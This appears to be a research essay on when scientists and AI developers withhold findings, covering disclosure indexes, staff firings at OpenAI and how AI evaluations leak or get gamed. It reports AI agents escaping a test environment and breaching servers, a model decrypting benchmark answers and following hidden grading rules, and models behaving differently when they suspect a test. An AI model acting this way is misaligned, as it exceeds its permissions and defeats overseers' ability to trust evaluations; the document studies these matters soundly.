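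Individual cases are better evidence of speed. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its advisory came out, although nobody had published attack code. For Langflow, which people use to build AI applications, it took 20 hours. But security companies write up the fast cases, so these two are weak evidence about the typical flaw. The time to attack did not drop noticeably in the US catalogue of exploited flaws, which is a broader sample of detected attacks.

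It seems that attackers can now exploit some flaws very quickly but still don't do so with most. The speed matters more to maintainers, since it is rarely obvious in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

### What restrictions did to research

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed two laws on dangerous pathogens. They required laboratories to register and scientists to pass background checks, and they barred some people from working with the organisms. Many biologists expected the rules to drive researchers away.

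*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examines whether the two laws harmed research. It counts papers, authors and collaborations in anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws, and uses a less restricted bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, as a comparison. There were more papers, authors and newcomers after 2002. More institutions worked together, and the research did not become concentrated in a few of them. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but such collaboration shrank in anthrax research that did not need live, virulent bacteria.

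They found that authors left the field and were replaced by others more quickly than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The larger change was that the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell, so each paper cost roughly two to five times as much.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused. The government increased biodefence spending enormously at the same time, which could easily have produced more papers despite the rules. The spending could also have raised the cost per paper, because secure laboratories take years to build and new grants take years to produce publications. *Klebsiella* research got no comparable surge in funding, so comparing the two fields can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the money. Because the rules limited who could handle pathogens, not what scientists could publish, this evidence is a better guide to how managed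 access to materials hinders research than to how withholding results does.

Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) studies the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on about 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. Most of the applications were in fields useful to the war, such as radar and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. Gross found that the orders seemed to keep the inventions out of public view, but that they also reduced later invention building on this work and made it harder to turn the inventions into products.

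The patent study is more relevant to withheld research because the inventions already existed when officials issued the orders. However, officials chose the inventions with the most military value, which might have had an unusual history even without the orders. The orders were also legally binding and issued in wartime. Neither study provides much evidence about scientists who choose to withhold their work, but both suggest that restriction can work as intended and still have serious drawbacks.

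### What researchers say and what they do

American geneticists overwhelmingly endorsed sharing in principle. For *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Campbell and colleagues surveyed what they did in practice, sending a questionnaire to 2,893 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 US universities, of whom 64% replied. Among geneticists who had asked a colleague for data or materials behind a published paper in the previous three years, 47% had been refused at least once. Only 12% of geneticists said they had refused such a request themselves.

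These figures may be consistent, although they seem to conflict. About 10% of requests failed, and if every request carries that risk, a person who makes six has a 47% chance of at least one refusal. A few people with popular data could also account for many of the refusals. Still, scientists probably remember being turned down better than turning others down.

Of the geneticists who admitted withholding material, 80% said that it took too much effort to produce. The danger of misuse was not among the main reasons.

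Tests of actual behaviour show less sharing than surveys do. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), by Gabelica and colleagues, describes requests for data from 1,792 biomedical papers that had promised to provide it on request. Researchers supplied the data for only 122 of the papers (6.8%), and most never answered. Some of the messages may have gone to dead addresses, and researchers are less likely to act on a request from a stranger than on one from a colleague. Even so, a promise to share data is clearly a weak guide to whether researchers will share it.

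Researchers can support openness and still withhold this much because sending data takes more effort than agreeing with a principle. *View from the Bench* (2005), a survey of academic biomedical researchers by Walsh, Cho and Cohen, found that competition and the effort of supplying materials predicted refusals, while patents on the materials made little difference. A study of whether danger reduces sharing would have to account for both competition and effort, which most studies do not.

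*A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009) asked life scientists about the danger of research being misused. The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 of the association's members to take part, and roughly a fifth answered at least some of the questions. About 15% of respondents, 260 people, said they had changed their behavior because of worries about misuse, although no rule required it. Some had avoided a project or a collaboration, and others had held back results.

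This survey is the most direct evidence that biologists restrained themselves without an order. But so few people answered that the true share of biologists who held back is very uncertain. If nobody who ignored the survey had changed anything, the share would be under 3%. The scientists also reported their own motives, and some may have cited caution about bioweapons because it sounds better than fear of being scooped. The survey came out two years before the bird flu papers, so it can't show whether restraint has grown since.

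Security researchers have a clearer shared practice. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports a survey of 414 researchers, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration helped organise. Of those surveyed, 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor. Only 15% expected a bounty in return for disclosure.

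The survey was open to volunteers, so it has no meaningful response rate. People who sell flaws to governments or criminals had little reason to take part, so 92% is probably too high for everyone who finds flaws. Fear of lawsuits could also make researchers cooperate less, even if their views about what is right did not change.

Machine-learning researchers were fairly open to restriction even when their models were far less capable than they are now. In late 2019, some months after the argument over GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They received 524 replies, from 17% of those invited, and 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it.

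That majority may have little to do with cheaper exploitation, since the survey was run only once, under one set of conditions. A repeat in 2026 could at least show whether support has grown along with the danger, and could include a question on what researchers would think of a colleague who published without any review.

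## What AI developers publish and withhold, and whether safety or competition explains it

Individual researchers' opinions about openness matter less in AI than in 2019, because a few companies now build the strongest models and decide what outsiders learn about them. By most measures, these companies have become less open. They often say they withhold information to protect the public from misuse, but their competitors would profit from the same information.

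### The warning of 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some AI findings for security reasons. At the time, AI research leaned strongly towards openness. The 26 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, expected AI to make attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. They cited embargoes on disclosing software flaws as a precedent.

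They listed options to study rather than proposing a rule. Researchers could assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, or share some results only within a trusted group. Companies could also keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it without seeing how it worked. That has since become the usual way to sell the strongest models. It lets a company watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible, but it also protects trade secrets, so the choice to sell this way is weak evidence of a company's motive.

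In 2018, AI researchers who withheld results were usually protecting intellectual property. A report that year by Brundage and colleagues warned companies not to use misuse as an excuse when their real concern was competition, and asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to explain the reasons publicly. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions, partly to prevent the same abuse. But people may not believe a developer's public explanation. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing fears of misuse, one critic suggested that it was a way to create hype.

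### How much less open developers have become

Counts of published papers don't show AI companies publishing less. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had an industry author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Delaney, Guest and Williams later counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Roughly speaking, companies published as many papers as ever in those years but left out more of what matters.

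OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but omitted the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. It cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding these details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous.

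Google's rules moved in a similar direction. In 2019 it said it reviewed research for potential abuse. In early 2023, according to the *Washington Post*, its head of AI told staff to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said the company had stopped a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than OpenAI's. A person close to DeepMind said the company did not block papers about security flaws, as long as the affected companies had time to fix them. These are staff accounts, and outsiders can't check them against a published rule. If they are right, DeepMind was delaying papers because of their commercial value while letting through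 some of the papers most useful to attackers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the best numbers on what companies disclose about their main AI models, scoring each company on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Change in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
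| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | First edition, using public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators, and the first Chinese companies |

The averages exaggerate the changes. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly, since their reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Four newcomers with low scores, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, account for nearly half of the 17-point drop in 2025. Without them the average would have been about 49.

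Individual companies' scores are better evidence, although they also reflect the new indicators. From 2024 to 2025 Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from being the two most open to the two least open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Most large developers seem to have become less open in 2025, but by less than the averages suggest.

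### Misuse or rivals

Developers who mainly fear misuse should hide whatever would help an attacker most and publish the rest, even if competitors benefit. Those who mainly fear rivals should hide whatever would save a competitor time and money, and worry much less about publishing harmful findings that have no commercial value. Both motives often lead to the same choice. For example, a full recipe for the best model would be worth billions to a rival and would also let more people build a dangerous model, so either motive could explain keeping it secret. Telling the motives apart requires cases where they would lead to different choices.

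| Information | Use to attackers | Use to rivals | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods of the best models | Indirect | Great | Kept most details secret since about 2023 |
| Training data, computing and energy use | Slight | Considerable | Disclosed little |
| New weaknesses in widely used ciphers | Great | Slight | Kept the details secret, after consulting the government |
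| Pretraining loss | Slight | Some | Kept it secret for years, then published it in late 2026 |

The index mostly supports the commercial explanation. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing, and the use and effects of their models. A list of data suppliers or a figure for carbon emissions would probably not help anyone carry out an attack. Companies were more forthcoming about tests of dangerous abilities, although they often left out the methods.

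Concern about misuse explains the choices of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba especially poorly. All three had released the weights of their main models but disclosed little about how they had made them, which is partly why they averaged only 30 points on the index. A company worried mainly about misuse would do nearly the reverse.

The type of customer seems to matter too. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell to businesses, averaged 78 points, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney scored 14, even though its image generator is surely less useful to a bioterrorist than a leading chatbot is. Training data also attracts copyright lawsuits, so some companies may withhold information about it mainly to avoid being sued.

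Fear of misuse better explains restrictions on models and on particular attacks. Anthropic gave up general sales of Claude Mythos Preview when it limited the model to selected defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI also have little to gain commercially from hiding the weaknesses they found in common ciphers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards at that level. The announcement was also good advertising, but the safeguards cost money and annoy some paying customers.

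Sutskever's forecast has therefore been fairly accurate. Developers withheld their training methods in 2023, when competition was the stronger reason, and added restrictions on dangerous abilities as models gained them. These later restrictions fit the claim that cheaper exploitation leads to secrecy, but the earlier ones, which account for much of what outsiders can no longer read, mostly don't.

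Safety and competition don't explain every decision to withhold research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* covers the departure of Tom Cunningham, who had worked on the economic effects of AI. A study of job losses doesn't help attackers and hardly helps rivals, but it can embarrass a company that sells the technology. OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Miles Brundage, the 2018 report's lead author, later ran policy research at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

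### The disclosures of late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before further training turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that the record would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that, and he wanted developers to use the figure to compare their models and eventually to agree on how fast to advance.

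Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the disclosure to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. People had argued for years about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the first real evidence from a closed laboratory as "great and rare transparency".

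OpenAI's release of its models' perplexity figures is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because the company gave rivals information and received nothing immediate in return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making a real sacrifice. But the figures show how fast OpenAI's models improved without showing how it improved them, so a rival still has to find the methods. Rapid progress also impresses investors. And if developers ever agree on limits, OpenAI may find it easier to comply with limits based on the measure it proposed.

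On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. In the sharing game of Haeussler and colleagues, each side keeps sharing while it expects the other to do the same in later rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one round, which took twelve days. If either company published a figure that made it look bad, that would be stronger evidence of a new habit of sharing.

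OpenAI has published incident reports that make it look bad. In July it revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. But the Australian government did not hear until September that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a Medicare data portal in June, *Information Age* reported. By then OpenAI was under heavy public pressure, so the reports don't show what it would have published without that pressure.

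Outside evaluators are also getting more access, with conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit evaluator METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies decided what non-public evidence of theirs METR could publish, but had no control over its conclusions. In November OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, one of the four. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

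The mention of intellectual property makes the commercial motive explicit. OpenAI has also borrowed from software security. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay has a safety rationale, so the same agreement can easily serve both safety and commercial purposes.

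Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's programme fell far short of that. No outsider can read the company's internal chat. Assessors at Apollo Research, one of the four groups involved, must include OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

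### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The rules about talking to employees were sensitive because OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety a few weeks earlier, around the start of October: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

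Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They said that the investigation had no precedent and that Korbak did his best to follow policies the company was making up as it went along. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for misbehaviour. He had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed that senior staff supported him. Wang still had access to an executive's email from earlier recruiting work, though she had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

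OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not connect the firings with METR. It has not published the details.

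The two sides disagree most plainly about whether the rules were clear. Dated copies of the policies and the messages in question could probably settle that, but outsiders have neither. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the information was dangerous, commercially valuable or merely confidential, so the case can't help decide whether safety or competition explains the secrecy.

It is also weak evidence that a norm has changed. An employer can punish people for doing something that their colleagues admire. On Bicchieri's definition, a norm depends on what people in the group expect of each other, so better evidence would be whether other safety researchers thought the three had shared too much. The public criticism that followed was directed largely at their employer. Twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI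 whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking in April 2024, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that both had worked on safety. OpenAI has therefore been willing to enforce confidentiality against safety staff for at least two years.

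The dismissals could still change behaviour, whoever is right about the facts. Employees who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably have fewer of them, even if they still think openness is right. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but that work did not end: METR is one of the four groups in the November programme. A better test of the effect on employees would be whether those who have not been approved in advance still approach the assessors, and what happens to them if they do.

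### Forecasting from less commercial fields

Academic cryptographers and biologists usually lose credit when they withhold a result, but an AI company that withholds a training method keeps an advantage over its rivals. The company may therefore choose secrecy before anyone considers the danger, which makes a response to danger harder to detect. Suppose growing danger leads people to withhold one finding in five, regardless of its commercial value. In a field that used to publish everything, the share withheld rises from 0% to 20%. In a company that already withholds 60% for commercial reasons, it rises only to 68%, because most of the dangerous findings were already secret.

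If competition intensifies while models become more dangerous, a forecaster can just as easily make the opposite mistake and attribute secrecy to the danger when competition would have caused it anyway.

Secrecy for safety and secrecy for competition should also end at different times. A trade secret loses much of its value once rivals catch up, which may take only months, and a company may then publish it even though it has become more dangerous. A company may also keep a harmless method secret for years because nobody else has found it. Apart from the vendors and brokers in the software trade, the older fields offer little guidance on either case.

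They should be a better guide to findings that competitors don't much want. Many safety results are of this kind, such as a way past a model's safeguards or a test for dangerous knowledge of biology. If developers start withholding more of these while competition stays about the same, fear of misuse is a likely reason. It is much harder to predict whether developers will publish a method that makes a model both safer and better at its job, because a company could have good commercial reasons to hide it even if it posed no danger.

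## Sharing AI evaluations: test questions, methods and results

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release.

Researchers can publish or withhold four parts of an evaluation separately: the software that runs the test and marks the answers; the questions, with their correct answers or a scoring rule; the raw outputs, usually called transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did; and the conclusions, which are the scores and what the evaluators infer from them.

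Most of the danger in sharing AI evaluations comes from publishing the test questions. A company can accidentally train its model on them, which inflates the model's score. This is hardly exploitation, since the company hasn't attacked anyone, but it can cause harm if somebody trusts the score and releases a model that is less safe than it looked.

### Models train on the questions

Contamination means that test questions have got into a model's training data. It usually starts innocently. Researchers post a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models), and other people copy it into code repositories, papers and blog posts. Programs that gather web pages for training collect the copies. A model trained on them may recite an answer it couldn't have worked out.

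*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of a large training dataset for text from well-known benchmarks. The dataset contained 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, which developers have used to test almost every recent model. A model trained on the dataset could have memorised those questions, but the overlap doesn't show that any model did or that its score rose.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on scores by creating a new version of GSM8k, a public test of about 8,500 primary-school maths problems. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from AI. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and 689 problems failed this check. After further checks, 1,205 remained. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time,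 close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

Some models did worse on the new test, by up to 8%. Scores tended to drop further for models that were more likely to generate the old questions, which suggests memorisation. The strongest models' scores hardly dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at maths to solve the new questions. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because scores fell for Mistral's smaller models but hardly changed for its largest, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of them.

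*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence from four base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and answer matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

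| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted average. That average understates a model's ability, because it gives no credit for questions that the model could have solved anyway. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to under 4%, and its real ability surely lies somewhere in between. The check can also miss questions that a model trained on but doesn't recite. Outsiders can't run it on the leading closed models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

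Developers can filter test questions out of their training data, but the usual filters look for matching strings of text. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that these filters miss reworded or translated questions. A fairly small model trained on such questions scored about as well as GPT-4.

### Developers tune for the score

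A public test can mislead people even if none of its questions gets into the training data. Researchers try many techniques and keep the ones that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so over time they accumulate techniques that suit that benchmark but may not help much elsewhere. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this can happen to developers acting in good faith.

MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in their own test by timing people on both versions.

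Kimi-K3.1-Pro's responses also seemed to reflect rules that appeared only in the hidden marking software. One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example is fairly weak, because anyone trained in harmony might guess similar ranges. But when Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the hidden rule. In the repeat study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro produced apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

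### The questions teach something dangerous

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators have to write questions and answers about how to make one, or about closely related topics. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, tests related knowledge, with the most sensitive material removed. Anyone can use it, but a high score is only indirect evidence of a dangerous ability.

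The non-profit SecureBio went further with its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Because the test collects practical knowledge that an inexperienced attacker lacks, SecureBio shares the questions with selected developers and researchers instead of posting them. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would require this kind of managed access for some pathogen data.

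Nobody seems to have measured how much a person could learn from reading such a test, and the experiment would be hard to run safely. A few hundred questions may not teach much, especially to somebody who can already ask a capable chatbot. Keeping the test secret is useful either way, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly high score and would also learn some of the dangerous know-how.

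### Models recognise the test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. In the same round of work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment because the model's frequent talk of being tested would have made the results unreliable.

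The 96% figure doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real work, because it might consider the possibility of a test during real work too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured that ability in 12 earlier models by asking them to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, models may be worse at recognising tests when they aren't asked directly, as they were in this study.

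None of this is evidence that publishing tests causes models to recognise them. Tests often look artificial, and a model could notice that in a test it has never seen. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the possibility that models react to the format of a prompt without understanding its context.

The published material clearly did matter in one case. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had occasionally identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research. The test's makers had posted the answers online in encrypted form, and the model found and decrypted them.

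Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good to an evaluator would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was looking for changed its score substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the score in opposite directions.

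A tentative result from a forum post seems to conflict with this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. If so, publishing a test's purpose and scoring rule could distort later results even if every question stayed secret.

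Researchers could check this by writing two matched tests and publishing only one. If publication matters, models that finished training after the test was published should recognise it more often than the private one, while older models should show no such difference.

### How evaluators protect their tests

The simplest protection is a held-out set of questions that are kept private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions that don't count towards the score. Zhang and colleagues also kept their maths problems private, but promised to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95%. This works much like an embargo with a deadline, since outsiders can inspect the questions once they are no longer very useful.

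Evaluators normally have to share even private questions with a closed model's developer, because testing the model means sending them to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers don't typically train on questions they receive this way, but held back a few extra problems in case they did.

Other groups publish their questions with a marker, a long random code in every file, so that developers can drop any document containing it from their training data. This works only if developers run the filter and everyone who copies a question also copies the code. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, used such a marker, but OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that parts of the collection had got into the training data by mistake. Markers can also help detect such failures, because a model that can complete the code has probably trained on a file containing it, though that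 file could be an article about the marker rather than the test itself.

Evaluation software is mostly open. AISI's Inspect gives evaluators a common way to build and run tests, and in June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of its evaluation software. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to act out situations with the model under test and another to score the conversation. Because Petri can invent new situations, publishing it reveals less than publishing a fixed list of questions would, although models might still learn to recognise its style. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to work with any test that runs on Inspect, which would have been much harder if every group had kept its software private.

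Li and colleagues also released their transcripts, which lets others check the work. But the transcripts contain the test questions, and a future model trained on a collection that separates tests from real use could learn to tell them apart. The effect may be negligible with only 746 transcripts.

Developers share some private results under certain conditions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on what the company redacts. The evaluator METR reviewed the report's case about misalignment, and Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the review had no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they could examine its reasoning better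 than the evidence behind it. Transluce expects to examine the evidence more directly at OpenAI, where it will review private alignment tests and many transcripts. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

### The case against private tests

Outsiders can't find mistakes in test questions that are kept private. Even in primary-school maths, almost a third of the draft problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned failed the first independent check. Because MMLU was public, Gema and colleagues could examine its questions, and they estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% contained errors.

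A private test can also favour whoever has access to it, which was the complaint about FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set. Epoch AI conceded that it had not made this clear enough, including to the mathematicians who wrote problems.

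Epoch AI said in a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The press covered the dispute within weeks, under headlines such as Meyer's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. But a company can benefit from questions without training on them, for example by seeing which kinds of problem its model gets wrong and working on those. OpenAI's rivals did not have this opportunity, and outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise.

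A held-out set can settle some of these doubts if it is large enough. Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, luck could move its score on 50 of them by 12 percentage points either way. For a model that solves 80% of the 1,205 maths problems from Zhang and colleagues, the margin is only about 2 points. Fifty problems would therefore be enough to detect wholesale memorisation, but might not be enough to detect a modest unfair advantage.

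Epoch AI now describes a set of 338 problems, 12 of which are public, and discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the rest. This lets readers discount OpenAI's scores, but it doesn't give other developers the same access.

Developers also rely on evidence that outsiders can't reproduce. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. Evidence from monitoring is less prone to contamination, but outsiders have to rely on what the company reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that such reports can leave out the most useful information. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, but according to cheema, it gave little or no estimate of how much that changed the model's behaviour,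 or in which direction.

### What the costs predict

It takes a developer almost no effort to inflate a score with published questions, and it often happens by accident. This was already true when most benchmarks were public, so easier exploitation can't explain much of the move to private questions. Researchers have now seen public tests fail, which probably explains more of it.

Easier discovery also matters less for AI evaluations than for software vulnerabilities. Two people writing maths problems won't independently produce the same 1,205, the way two people searching a browser may find the same flaw. A private test therefore stays secret until somebody leaks it or sends it to a developer. This doesn't protect the dangerous facts in a virology test, which other scientists or AI models can discover independently.

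Evaluators can fix a spoiled test by writing new questions, but there is no comparable fix for a leak of dangerous know-how. New questions are easy to write for primary-school arithmetic and expensive for FrontierMath, which needs skilled mathematicians.

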